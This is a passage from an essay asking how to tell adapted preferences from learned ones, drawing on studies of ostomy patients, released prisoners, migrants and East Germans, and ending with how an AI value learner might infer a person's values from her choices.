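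This is good evidence that people who have a reservoir want to keep it. It is weaker evidence that they had accepted the ileostomy and then changed their minds. They had agreed to major surgery to avoid a permanent ileostomy, so many of them presumably disliked it from the start. For those who had one, it was a temporary stage before the reservoir, and the patients in Michigan did not adapt in that situation. They were also comparing their present life with one they remembered from years before, when they were recovering from major surgery. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had recorded the patients' opinions while they had the ileostomy.

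Recovered patients may also end up much like people who never had an ostomy. *The Effect of a Temporary Stoma on Long-term Functional Outcomes* (2023) compares people who had a temporary ostomy with people who did not, all after rectal cancer surgery. Those who had one reported slightly better physical functioning, but the difference disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons, and no other aspect of quality of life differed. How long people had waited for the reversal made almost no difference. So a low opinion of the bag does not seem to come from lasting damage to their lives. But the survey measured their current quality of life, and people who live equally well after an ostomy can still disagree about whether they could have put up with it.

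### Satisfaction, trade-offs and preferences

Some of these studies measured satisfaction and others measured trade-offs, and the two can give opposite results. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave handheld computers to 49 people who needed dialysis three times a week and to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the devices prompted them at random moments to rate their mood from −2 to 2. The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about a third of the eligible patients took part, so the most exhausted may be missing. Those who did take part knew they were unwell and rated their health much lower than the healthy group did.

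This is hedonic adaptation, the partial return of satisfaction after a change for better or worse. Patients who adapt may still want to be well. Loewenstein and Ubel cite earlier research by Torrance, which found that many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys. Similarly, the rising satisfaction of the Michigan patients with permanent ostomies doesn't show that any of them would have turned down a reversal.

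Patients also don't seem to be claiming more satisfaction than they feel. In a telephone survey that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, researchers told half of a group of people with Parkinson's disease that the call came from the clinic that treated them. The other half believed that a local university was surveying people in the area about their lives. Both halves reported the same average satisfaction.

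The time trade-off comes closer to measuring preferences because it forces people to choose, but it has its own problems. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that when sighted people answer such questions about blindness, their answers measure fear. They are imagining the loss of their sight, which may be nothing like a blind person's ordinary day. The former colostomy patients may have answered in a similar way, since for them the question was about going back to living with a colostomy.

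Fear cannot explain all of it, because current patients already have a colostomy and would still give up about 19 months out of ten years to be rid of it. At most, fear accounts for the additional 24 or 25 months that former patients and the public would give up. An experiment by Damschroder and colleagues, which Loewenstein and Ubel report, casts some doubt on that too. The researchers asked people to think about good and bad events in their past and whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. In earlier work, this exercise had raised people's estimates of how good life with paraplegia or an amputated leg would be. But it had no significant effect on how many years, or how much risk of death, people would accept to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. They seem to have understood that they would probably be happy enough, and wanted to avoid the condition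 anyway. However, the exercise may have corrected their expectations without calming their fear.

The time trade-off also mixes a person's view of her condition with her view of a long life. A woman who wants to see her daughter grow up may refuse to give up a single month, even though she hates the bag. Her value for life with a colostomy would then be 1, the same as that of someone who doesn't mind it. If she is asked again after the reversal, when her daughter has left home, she may give up two years without having changed her mind about the bag. The question also offers an imaginary cure that always works, whereas a patient has to decide about an operation that can go wrong.

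Loewenstein and Ubel think measures of mood miss some of what people care about, including meaning and what Sen calls capabilities. Kidney failure reduces what a person can do, and she may care about that even if it hardly affects her mood. Someone with a colostomy may want to be able to swim without thinking about the bag, even if she rarely swims. After a reversal she might live much as before and feel no happier, but she would still have something she had been willing to give up months of her life to get.

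## Evidence from released prisoners

Release from prison restores many options at once, from when to eat to whom to live with, whereas reversing a colostomy restores only one. People who have served long sentences often come out expecting little and wanting a fixed routine, time alone and few decisions. If these preferences are adaptive, release should undo them.

A man released after fifteen years in prison may prefer to spend his evenings alone. If this preference is only an adaptation to having no safe company, he will lose it once he has that option. If he discovered in prison how much he enjoys reading, he will keep it even after trying company again. If it is a habit, he will probably keep it for a while and lose it slowly as he builds a new routine. A quick change is therefore good evidence of adaptation, but a lasting preference could come from learning, strong habit or entrenchment.

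### Adjustment inside prison

For *Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates* (1988), Zamble and Porporino interviewed 133 men (122 according to one summary) in penitentiaries in Ontario, Canada, and followed them for 16 months from the start of their terms. Many suffered severe distress at first, but few developed lasting emotional problems, and the men's behaviour improved very little.

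Researchers who followed 25 long-term prisoners for more than seven years also found no general deterioration. Over time, the men worked more and socialised less, but they did not steadily lose contact with people outside. They may have come to prefer solitude, or they may have kept to themselves because getting drawn into other people's trouble can delay a prisoner's release.

Getting used to prison is also different from liking it. One of the 15 life-sentenced men interviewed for *Mature Coping Among Life-Sentenced Inmates* said, "I hate it, but I can adapt and accept and get along." Fourteen of the 15 coped but were chronically unhappy. They had learned to live without things they still wanted, which is closer to Breakey's resignation than to the fox's scorn.

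The best figures on how prisoners' wants change come from a questionnaire that Richards devised in the 1970s. He listed 20 problems, such as missing somebody or being bored, and asked prisoners to rate from 1 to 5 how often they had each one and how hard it was to deal with. A problem that never occurred scored 0, and any other problem's severity score was the product of the two ratings, up to 25. Richards compared 11 British prisoners who had served less than 18 months with 11 who had served at least eight years. The two groups mostly agreed on the worst problems, and he concluded that long imprisonment does not necessarily make its problems harder to bear.

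Hulley, Crewe and Wright (2015), in *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment*, gave a longer version to 294 men in 16 English prisons. All had received life sentences with a minimum term of at least 15 years when they were 25 or younger. The researchers grouped the men by how much of the minimum term they had served. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Problem | First sixth (58 men) | Up to a third (100) | Up to two thirds (86) | Last third (27) | Past the minimum (20) |
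|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.55 | 17.19 | 17.56 | 17.14 | 10.20 |
| Missing little luxuries | 13.75 | 12.37 | 10.99 | 9.93 | 5.35 |
| Having to follow other people's rules | 16.47 | 15.32 | 13.51 | 15.07 | 11.74 |
| Wishing for more privacy | 11.11 | 9.48 | 8.29 | 11.25 | 10.20 |

The scores for luxuries look most like adaptation, since they fall at every stage. The men hardly got used to missing people until after the minimum term, and those in the last third still found other people's rules almost as hard to bear as newcomers did. If long imprisonment made most people want others to decide for them, the men in the last third should have minded the rules less than they did.

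Even the clearest declines are hard to interpret. Scores differed significantly between stages for only 14 of the 39 problems in the survey, and almost all of those differences involved the 20 men past their minimum term. Some prisoners near the end of their sentences were in open prisons, where they may have missed luxuries less because they had more of them. The men at different stages also differed in other ways, such as the share who said they were innocent, which was 87 per cent in the first sixth and 30 per cent past the minimum. As with the patients' satisfaction, a man who gives a problem a low score may still prefer to have what he lacks.

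Leigey and Ryder gave Richards's questions to 18 American men serving life without parole, who had served 30.5 years on average. If hopelessness helps people adjust, as the study of ostomy patients suggested, these men should have adjusted more than most. Yet they ranked missing little luxuries as their worst problem, followed by missing their social life and missing somebody. The ranking doesn't show how strongly they felt, because even a mild longing can come first if the others are milder. But it does show that, after about three decades, the men still wanted some of what they lacked.

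Researchers disagree about what coping with prison does to a person. Some think it changes a prisoner's attitudes temporarily, leaving him in a kind of "deep freeze" so that he can readjust after release. Hulley and colleagues suspect that many problems stop hurting because the prisoner has become a different person. Men they interviewed described themselves as colder, more detached and less willing to be around people. If the first view is right, preferences formed in prison should disappear after release, and the option-restoration test would class them as adaptive. If the second is right, they should remain, and the test would class them as learned, although the men may have learned little about life outside.

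### After release

Liem and Kunst (2013), in *Is there a recognizable post-incarceration syndrome among released "lifers"?*, interviewed 25 former prisoners at length about their lives. They had served an average of 19 years and, according to Prison Insider's *How prison changes people*, were living in Boston; two were women. Besides symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, Liem and Kunst found three kinds of difficulty. The former prisoners distrusted people and struggled with relationships and decisions, felt disoriented in public places and in company, and felt that they did not belong in the present.

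These interviews are evidence that some effects of prison continue after release. They are weaker evidence about preferences, since a person who struggles to make decisions may still want very much to make them. They also took place only after release, so they can't show which of the 25 interviewees were already distrustful before their arrest.

Ben Crewe's article *'Sedative Coping', Contextual Maturity and Institutionalization Among Prisoners Serving Life Sentences* (2024) links coping well in prison with difficulty after release. Prisoners suppress their feelings because they can do so little about what happens to them or their families. Russell Webster's *"Sedative coping" in life sentence prisoners* describes released people who needed the kind of time alone they had in their cells. One said he wanted to feel things normally and understood the feelings, but "they're shut off".

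This man says he would rather be close to his family but cannot, though an observer who saw him avoid them might conclude that he prefers to be alone. His detachment has continued since his release, but it is not a learned preference and may not be a preference at all. Others did regain strong feelings, but found them uncomfortable or overwhelming. Someone who retreats from these feelings may be avoiding the pain of readjusting, which might pass if he could bear it long enough. Crewe regards the article as exploratory, partly because he could interview few released prisoners.

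The psychologist Craig Haney (2001), in *The Psychological Impact of Incarceration*, describes how such changes can become permanent. Institutionalisation is the process by which people absorb an institution's norms into how they think, feel and act. In Haney's account, prisoners at first resist having others run their lives, then find it more or less natural, and may finally depend on the prison to organise their day. In extreme cases they become very uncomfortable when they regain their freedom. Haney stresses that such cases are rare, and that the effects vary from person to person and are often reversible.

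When its effects last, institutionalisation is a case of entrenchment, because people still want little freedom after they get it back. Haney adds that few institutionalised people notice the change, which fits Elster's idea of a drive that works unnoticed.

But several things could keep a former prisoner attached to a prison routine. He may have lost the skill of organising his own day, much as the pianist's fingers stiffened, or he may be repeating what he has done for years. He may also want solitude because he learned in prison that company is dangerous, which was true there. Haney cites McCorkle's study of a maximum-security prison in Tennessee, where over 40 per cent of prisoners avoided dangerous areas, about as many spent extra time in their cells for safety, and more than a quarter kept a weapon nearby. If he assumes that company is also dangerous in his new neighbourhood, he will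 stay at home and, like the man who avoids the baths, may never find out that he is wrong.

### Choosing prison over supervision

Willingness to choose prison over a life outside is more direct evidence of a preference than a report of feeling detached. The criminologists Peter Wood, Harold Grasmick and David May have asked American prisoners how much of a community sanction, such as intensive supervision, they would accept to avoid a given prison term. Some would rather go to prison. They may have grown attached to it, or they may be making a sensible calculation.

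Suppose a man rates a month in prison at 10 points of misery and a month of supervision at 4. A year in prison then totals 120 points and two years of supervision total 96, so he should choose supervision. But suppose he also thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of breaking a rule after a year and having to serve the prison year anyway. Failing would bring him 48 + 120 = 168 points, which raises the expected misery of supervision to 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 168 = 124.8 points. He chooses prison, although he finds each month of it more than twice as bad. Researchers could identify people like him by also offering supervision that carries no risk of prison. Choosing prison even then would be better evidence of institutionalisation.

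Rennie and Crewe (2023), in *'Tightness', autonomy and release*, found similar worries among men serving mandatory life sentences in England and Wales. After release, these men are on a life licence until they die, and the authorities can return them to prison if they break its conditions. Many expected the licence to be extremely restrictive, and some retreated from the idea of release altogether. They were comparing prison with a supervised life and might have welcomed an unsupervised one, so their reluctance is weak evidence that they had stopped wanting freedom.

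### Why release is a poor test

Release seldom restores the life that a prisoner lost. The Prison Reform Trust's *New report highlights significant barriers to reintegration faced by long term prisoners* (2025) summarises interviews with 20 people who had left prison after long sentences. They struggled to find homes and work and to rebuild relationships, partly because of the stigma of their convictions, and their licence conditions made it hard to act independently. If such a person rarely goes out, it may be because he has a curfew, no money or nobody to visit, and his low expectations may be accurate.

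Trauma produces some of the same behaviour as adaptation. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a University of Cincinnati team that counts post-traumatic stress disorder among five components of post-incarceration syndrome, along with distrust and other institutionalised traits. People with the syndrome may always sit with their backs to a wall. They may want to go out as much as ever but be afraid to, like the woman who is afraid to enter the café. The list also includes substance abuse and antisocial traits, which may have begun before the sentence. People who enter prison at 20 and leave at 40 would also probably have become calmer and more fond of routine with age anyway.

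Researchers also meet an unusual group of released prisoners. Parole boards decide who leaves, and they may favour prisoners who seem calm and self-controlled, including some who cope by shutting off their feelings. Those who adjust worst outside may be back in prison or hard to find. *Post-Release Success among Paroled Lifers* (Liem and Garcin, 2014) partly addresses this problem through interviews with 64 people who had served life sentences, some on parole and others back in custody. The sample still excludes people who were never released.

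Few researchers have interviewed the same prisoners before and after release. Ailie Rennie did so for her doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Release on Mandatory Life-Sentenced Prisoners' Identities* (2024). She held 36 interviews with 20 men, first after the parole board had approved their release and again five months after they left prison. The men knew at the first interview that they would be released, so any change prompted by the news may already have begun.

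Crewe, Hulley and Wright (2024), in *Life-Term Imprisonment From Young Adulthood*, describe a larger follow-up of people they had first interviewed years earlier, well before most could expect release. Between 2020 and 2023 they interviewed 120 of the original 146 again, including 20 of the 29 who had been released. The University of Cambridge's *Life imprisonment from young adulthood* project expects to complete its main book on the results by mid 2027. Even this study has no record from before prison, and its questions are about identity, coping and relationships rather than choices between specified options.

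The evidence is thin. The studies make it likely that some released prisoners keep prison habits and fears for years, but none can distinguish those with adapted preferences from those with learned ones.

### A better study

A decisive study would put the same choices to the same people before, during and after prison. Researchers could ask whether someone would rather spend a free evening alone or with friends, and how much he would pay to have his choice. They could do the same for a day someone else has planned and a day he must plan himself. Ideally, the first answers would come from a long-running survey of young people, a few of whom later go to prison, because awaiting trial already changes what people expect. After release, the researchers would repeat the questions several times over some years, asking about both the person's actual life and a life without supervision.

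Researchers would also need to know which options release had actually restored. They could offer some people leaving prison a secure home and help with work, choosing at random who receives these first. If the first group soon sought more company than those still waiting, poverty or insecurity had been holding the others back. If both groups stayed at home, the researchers could offer treatment for trauma and practice in everyday decisions before concluding that anyone preferred staying at home.

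The United States Supreme Court came close to creating the natural experiment. *I Wouldn't Change Who I've Become* explains that after *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) and *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), changes in state law allowed many people sentenced to life without parole as juveniles to seek resentencing and release. They had expected to die in prison, and the change did not depend on their preferences. Most people who had been just over 18 at the time of the crime gained no such chance. Researchers could have compared the two groups before and after the rulings, including everyone who became eligible, not only those who were released. Any difference that appeared before the releases began would have shown how hope affects people who had given it up.

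The earliest answers would be least informative for juveniles. Haney notes that those who enter an institution young have few settled habits of independence to go back to. Someone imprisoned at 16 has never chosen a flat, a job or how to spend an ordinary day as an adult, so he has no adult preferences that release could restore. The closest available substitute would be the preferences of people who grew up in the same neighbourhood and stayed out of prison.

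## Evidence from migrants and from people whose country changed

Migration is easier to study than release from prison because far more people move than finish long sentences. Researchers can also compare migrants with the people they left behind and with lifelong residents of the place they moved to. Someone who moves may face new food, prices, jobs and laws at once. The same can happen to people who stay put when their country's system of government changes, as it did for East Germans in 1990.

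### Jump, drift and persistence

A migrant's old preference, like a released prisoner's, can vanish at once, fade slowly or last. Suppose a woman grows up in an inland town where fish is scarce and expensive, says she prefers meat, and then moves to a port where fish is cheap. She may start eating fish in her first week, eat slightly more of it each year, or still eat only meat after thirty years.

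Each pattern fits several explanations, so researchers need further evidence to choose between them.

| Pattern after the move | Explanations that fit | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate jump | Price or supply forced the old choice, or the person had adapted shallowly | What she said before the move that she would choose if both options were equally easy to get |
| Slow drift | Habit wears off, she learns gradually, or pressure to fit in builds up | Whether better-informed people change sooner, and whether private choices change as fast as visible ones |
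| Persistence | She has learned, her preference is entrenched, or she has never tried the new option | Whether she has tried it, and whether there is any real difference to learn about |

Averages can also mislead. If 100 migrants all start out buying the brand they grew up with and two of them switch for good each year, the group's purchases change gradually, although each person switches all at once. Return migration can shift the average even if nobody's tastes change. If 50 of the 100 have the old tastes and 20 of those 50 go home, the share with the old tastes falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent (30 of the remaining 80).

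### Brands bought by people who moved

The market shares of everyday brands vary a good deal between American states. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) used this variation to find out how much people's shopping depends on where they live now and how much on where they lived before. Households scanned the barcodes of their groceries between October 2006 and October 2008, and the researchers asked household members where they were born, when they had left and how long they had lived in their current state. The final sample contained 38,098 households and 238 types of product, such as canned soup and cough drops. For each type, the researchers calculated what share of a household's purchases of the two best-selling brands went to the leader.

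They then scored each migrant on a scale where 0 means she buys like people who still live in the state where she was born, and 1 means she buys like people who were born in her new state and live there. For example, suppose the leading brand's share is 50 per cent in her old state and 70 per cent in her new one. If she buys it 62 per cent of the time, she scores (62 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.6.

Migrants score about 0.6 as soon as they have moved. The remaining gap takes more than 20 years to halve, and the researchers could still detect it among people who had moved 50 years earlier. Scores at first rise by about a tenth of the full gap per decade, so someone who followed migrants for only five years would see a rise from about 0.62 to 0.67 and might conclude that the rest of their old preferences were permanent.

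People make a jump of similar size whatever age they move, but those who move later converge more slowly afterwards. Those who moved at 25 or older still converge, so childhood does not fix tastes permanently. Even people who left before they were five score slightly below 1, possibly because their parents kept buying the old brands.

The jump does not show that the migrants' old preferences were adaptive. Moving changes each brand's price, advertising and shelf space, but not the person's past. On the researchers' more cautious estimate, price differences alone explain about a fifth of the variation in market shares between places. Someone who buys whichever of two similar colas is cheaper will switch if she moves to a place where the other one is cheaper, even though her preferences have not changed.

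To describe the slow part, Bronnenberg and colleagues use a model in which past purchases build up a stock of "brand capital". The chance y that a shopper picks the leading brand is

y = αμ + (1 − α)k

where μ is the chance that someone with no history of buying either brand would pick the leader in that state, and k is a weighted average of the shopper's own past purchases. They estimate α at 0.62, so what the shops offer now counts for 62 per cent of the choice and the shopper's past for the rest. Each year's purchases lose about 2.6 per cent of their influence annually, and half of it has gone after 26.5 years.

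The model also implies that a short disturbance has almost no lasting effect. If a price cut raises a brand's share from 50 to about 56 per cent and ends after a year, the share falls back to 50.1 per cent. By contrast, some London commuters kept a new route after a strike of only two days. Learning could explain the difference, since one journey is enough to discover a quicker route. But the brand researchers cite a study in which price cuts lasting days or weeks had large effects on later purchases, so a lasting response to a brief change does not prove learning.

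The researchers tested whether selection explained part of the jump, since people who move to California might already have had Californian tastes. The purchase records include 115 people who had moved within the past year, and their average score before moving was 0.093, which is not reliably different from 0. For 52 pairs of brands introduced in 1955 or later, migrants who had moved before a pair existed bought those brands much as locals did. If migrants were simply a different sort of shopper, they should have differed from locals here too.

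Bronnenberg and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate habit from learning, and that they chose a habit model mainly because it is simple. They also cite blind tests in which consumers often could not pick out their preferred brand, so there may be little to learn about many of these products. If a man cannot tell his cola from its rival without seeing the can, taste does not explain his thirty years of loyalty to it, though he may like the branding.

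### Rice, wheat and hunger

People can easily taste the difference between rice and wheat, and a poor family may go hungry if it insists on the more expensive one. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied 240,040 Indian households from surveys in 1983 and 1987–88. In about 6 per cent of these households, the husband or the wife had moved from another state. Atkin compared these migrants with neighbours in the same village or city block, who faced the same prices.

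Migrants consumed 1.6 per cent fewer calories per person than similar neighbours who spent the same amount on food. The gap was 7.2 per cent where both husband and wife had migrated and their home state's typical diet was a more expensive source of calories than the local diet. In this group, 57 per cent of households ate fewer calories than recommended, and Atkin estimates that 46 per cent would have done so with local tastes. Migrants whose home diet was especially cheap in their new village ate more calories than their neighbours.

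Atkin then tested whether the gap arose only because the migrants lacked information about local food. If so, it should disappear as they get to know the food. The gap did shrink, and on average it vanished among households whose most recent migrant had arrived at least 20 years earlier. But within this group, households whose home diet gave poor value still consumed 1.66 per cent less. Households with only one migrant also had a gap, although the other spouse already knew the local food. So did households whose head could read, and their gap was larger.

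He also compared migrant husbands with migrant wives. Women usually buy and prepare the food in Indian households, so ignorance should matter more when the wife is the newcomer. But among households whose home diet gave poor value, the gap was 3.3 per cent when only the husband had migrated and 1.9 per cent when only the wife had. Atkin attributes this to husbands having more power over household decisions. If he is right, the smaller gap does not show that wives lost their old tastes more easily, because a wife may miss the food of her childhood for decades while she cooks her husband's.

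These tests make it unlikely that the migrants kept to their old diet just because they did not know the new one, but they do not show that the migrants had learned that the old diet was better. In related work, Atkin traces regional tastes to habit and to the crops that grow well in each region. On that account, people from rice-growing areas prefer rice because rice was what they had, which makes the preference adaptive. But the preference can outlast the shortage of other grains by decades, so the option-restoration test would class it as learned, although "entrenched" describes it better.

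In an extreme case, such a preference may cost lives. Between 1.5 and 4 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Atkin quotes the official inquiry, which reported that the authorities had sent large supplies of wheat and millets but had little success in persuading people to eat them at home instead of rice. Wheat spoiled in the grain stores for lack of demand. Some of the hungry may not have known how to cook it, so their refusals, like the pianist's return to the radio, could reflect a missing skill as well as a preference.

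### Views of the state

Migrants have usually chosen to leave, whereas East Germans got a new economic system without moving. From 1945 to 1990 they lived under a Communist government that intervened heavily in the economy. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East Germans' views with those of West Germans after reunification.

The economists found that East Germans were more in favour of state intervention than West Germans, and that the difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under Communism longest. In a passage that Econlib (2005) quotes, they consider the opposite possibility, that 45 years of dictatorship might have turned people strongly against it, which would have been a case of what Elster calls counteradaptive change. In the 2005 working paper they report that the difference between East and West Germans remained after they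 allowed for people's economic incentives. They also found that East Germans were becoming more like West Germans, and calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

This change is mostly gradual, but it is hard to say what was changing. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, gives two explanations from the economists. Schools may have indoctrinated people, or people may have become used to an intrusive public sector. Neither would be learning in the relevant sense. A third explanation is that people learned from experience, since a woman who had held a guaranteed job for twenty years knew something about job security that her cousin in Hamburg did not. All three explanations predict that older people would differ most.

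*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) extends the comparison to 27 years after reunification. East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans, and the two groups were converging more slowly than before. The brand buyers' convergence also slowed over time. In both cases, the people who change easily may change early, leaving those who hardly change. Convergence may therefore take longer than the original estimate of one to two generations.

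East Germans born after reunification also shared some of their parents' views, which the 2023 article treats as evidence that families pass on preferences. They never lived under Communism, so they cannot have learned from that experience. They may have learned from what their parents told them, or picked up an attitude at home without learning any reasons for it. They may also have had their own reasons to want redistribution, since wages in the east stayed lower than in the west.

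Selection could also explain part of the difference between East and West Germans after reunification. Millions of people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. If those who disliked state control were the most likely to go, the remaining population would have favoured the state more than West Germans did, even if Communism had changed nobody's mind.

In *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, Luttmer and Singhal (2011) found that immigrants' support for redistribution closely followed the average view in the country where they were born. Birth country mattered as much as household income, and immigrants from countries that favour redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties that support it. They argue that selective migration cannot easily explain the pattern. An earlier version of the paper reports a weaker effect among people who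 had lived longer in their new country, which suggests that views drift over time. But the effect remained strong among immigrants' children, as it did among young East Germans.

### Fitting in

Migrants may also change because people around them expect it. Summarizing Luttmer and Singhal's research, The Wilson Quarterly (2011) reports that immigrants keep more of their home country's outlook in culturally diverse countries, while those in more uniform countries have to assimilate faster. Social pressure could explain this, but so could learning, because an immigrant who meets mostly locals hears more of their arguments and sees more of how they live.

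The brand study also tests whether migrants changed brands to fit in. Bronnenberg and colleagues identified products that people often consume in company from a package that shows the brand, such as beer, crisps and ketchup. If migrants were trying to fit in, they should have switched fastest on these products. But their immediate jump was smaller for these than for less visible products such as toothpaste, so it seems that few migrants changed brands to please their neighbours.

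Pressure is a more serious problem when the new country forbids a practice. Norway, Sweden and Denmark all prohibit female genital cutting. A mother who favoured the practice in Somalia might now tell an interviewer in Oslo that she would not have her daughter cut. She may have learned about the medical risks, or she may still favour cutting and be afraid to admit it. Or she may never have liked it and accepted it only because she thought her daughter could not marry otherwise, like the women in Begon's example who need to marry for economic security. Her support would then end as soon as her daughter had other prospects, and the test would class it as adaptive, although she had only ever supported cutting for the sake of the marriage.

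An anonymous questionnaire would make it easier for the mother to be honest. To tell whether she has learned something or is responding to her surroundings, researchers could ask what she would do if the family went back to a town where most girls undergo cutting. If she would still refuse, she has probably changed her mind about the practice itself. If she would go along with it, she may have adjusted to Oslo as she once adjusted to Somalia. But she might also give way to relatives while still objecting, so researchers would need to ask what she would want as well as what she would do.

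### A visa lottery for Tongans

None of these studies assigned people to a new country at random, and people who migrate tend to differ from those who stay in ambition, health and other ways. A New Zealand immigration ballot avoided this problem. In 2002 the government began admitting an additional 250 people a year by ballot from Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people. Applicants had to be between 18 and 45, and about one in ten won in the ballots from 2002 to 2005. Winners then had six months to obtain a full-time job offer in New Zealand. Because the winners were chosen at random, the losers' outcomes show roughly how the winners would have fared at home.

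Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (*Miserable Migrants?*, 2012) surveyed both groups in 2005 and 2008. About 15 per cent of the winners had not moved by the first survey. Comparing only those who had moved with the losers would have reintroduced selection bias, since people who find a job quickly may be unusual. The researchers therefore compared all the winners with all the losers and attributed the difference to the winners who had moved. For example, if winners earned $85 a week more than losers on average and 85 per cent of them had moved, the average gain per migrant would be 85 / 0.85 = $100.

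The real gains were far larger. Migrants' weekly wages rose by NZ$321 within a year, while the losers in Tonga earned an average of NZ$117 a week. By 2008, migration had roughly quadrupled household income. The effects on how people felt varied much more.

| Measure | Effect after about one year | Effect after about four years |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness (1–5) | No change | Down about 0.8 |
| Other aspects of mental health, such as calm and nervousness (4–20) | Up about 1.8 | Up about 3 |
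| Place on a ladder from poorest to richest (1–10) | Not asked | No change |
| Place on a ladder of social respect (1–10) | Not asked | Down about 0.9 |
| How well income meets everyday needs (1–4) | Not asked | Up at least 0.2 |

The loss of respect is unsurprising, since many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or civil servants in Tonga and started again as farmhands, cleaners or labourers. They went from well above the middle of Tonga's pay scale to well below the middle of their new country's.

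The researchers also asked migrants to place their former lives on the ladders. Men put their present position about three quarters of a step higher on the wealth ladder than the one they remembered having in Tonga. Yet they rated their present position no higher than the men who had lost the ballot rated theirs. Stillman and colleagues suggest that the migrants had lowered their opinion of their old position after seeing how people lived in New Zealand. The transplant patients also lowered their opinion of their earlier lives when they rated them after the operation. Anyone who applies the option-restoration test by asking migrants what they used to think should expect a similar distortion.

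By 2008 the migrants were less happy than they would have been in Tonga, but only one person in the sample had gone back. This suggests that a fall in happiness is poor evidence that people want their old options back. It does not prove that the others preferred New Zealand, because they may have stayed for their children's schooling or to send money home.

The ballot picked winners at random, but only from people who had applied. Someone who has persuaded himself that life abroad is not worth having doesn't enter. The people whom the lottery moved had therefore kept wanting to leave, and they are the least likely to have had adaptive preferences about staying. Stillman and colleagues also interviewed 116 households that had not applied, but these households were not moved to New Zealand, so the study could not test whether they would have liked living there. German reunification changed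 the options of everyone in East Germany, including those who had stopped wanting anything different, but it lacked a randomly chosen comparison group. An ideal study would choose people at random and include those who had stopped wanting to leave, but a government could hardly run one, since it would have to move people who had not asked to go.

### Whether persistence shows learning

Immigrants keep the view of redistribution common in their home country, whether favourable or doubtful, so they cannot all have found out which policy is better. Each group may have learned the good points of the system it knew and remained ignorant of the other's, like Alice in the fruit model, who never tries the fruit she underrates. That explanation becomes less plausible as people spend decades in their new country, and it cannot explain the same preferences in children who never lived in the old one.

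The brand study also includes moves in both directions, into and out of the states where a brand is popular. If shoppers had learned that the brand was better, those who moved in should change what they buy faster than those who moved out. The researchers averaged the two groups, so their results do not settle the question.

The economists who studied London had better reason to infer learning from persistence, because the effect was stronger where the Underground map was more misleading. None of the migration studies has an equivalent finding. A researcher could look for one by checking whether migrants stay most attached to the things they had the best opportunity to judge in their old home. Without such evidence, habit, upbringing and entrenchment explain a preference's persistence after a move as well as learning does.

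Atkin's results do support a weaker conclusion, that a preference can persist after people learn about the alternatives, even if it did not come from that learning. Families who have lived beside wheat-eaters for fifteen years, know what wheat costs and still buy rice did not learn to prefer rice by comparing the two, but they have had plenty of chances to reconsider. That may be all that matters to someone deciding what food to send them. Atkin recommends supplying the foods that hungry people already favour, or giving them vouchers so they can choose for themselves.

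## What a value learner could infer from natural experiments

Researchers who study migrants usually meet them only after the move, so they seldom know what any one person wanted before it. A value learner that served the same person for years could have a record from before, during and after a change in her options. Suppose an assistant plans a woman's journey to work. She walks across a footbridge until the council closes it for repairs, and then she takes the bus. Six months later the council reopens the bridge. Whether she goes back to walking is evidence of how much she cares about it, but how much the assistant can learn from her choice depends on its method for inferring values from choices.

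### From choices to values

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system learns to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works back from a person's behaviour to the reward function that best explains it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the method in 2000, on one of its advantages, which is that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a list of what the person does in each situation. A reward function can also carry over to new situations. An assistant that only copied the woman's behaviour during the repairs would go on planning bus journeys after the bridge reopened, while one that knew how much she valued walking could predict that she would cross.

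Most of these systems assume that people usually, though not always, choose what they value most. A common formula for the chance that a person picks option c from a set of options C is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the value of the option to her, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random. The system gives each possible set of values a starting probability, and then raises the probability of those that make her actual choices likely.

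The result depends heavily on C. Suppose β is 1 and the assistant thinks it equally likely that walking is worth one point more to the woman than the bus or one point less. On a day when both are open, she takes the bus with a chance of 0.73 if she prefers it and 0.27 if she prefers walking. An assistant that didn't know about the repairs would assume both were open, and would multiply the odds that she prefers the bus by about 2.7 each time she took it. After five working days the odds would be 148 to 1. With the correct set, which contains only the bus, she takes the bus with a chance of 1 whatever she prefers, so her journeys during the repairs leave the odds even.

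Even with the correct set, choices reveal only differences in value. If walking and the bus both became ten points better, the woman would choose exactly as before. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a condition from van der Laan and colleagues that would determine the values exactly. The system must know of some way of behaving that has an expected reward of zero in every situation. If working at home were always worth zero to her, the assistant could tell whether she had come to think less of walking or more of the bus. Mongin complained that ordinary utility theory could not express this contrast. But the assistant would have to assume that the closure had not changed her opinion of working at home, which her choices could not confirm.

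### Mistakes about what was open

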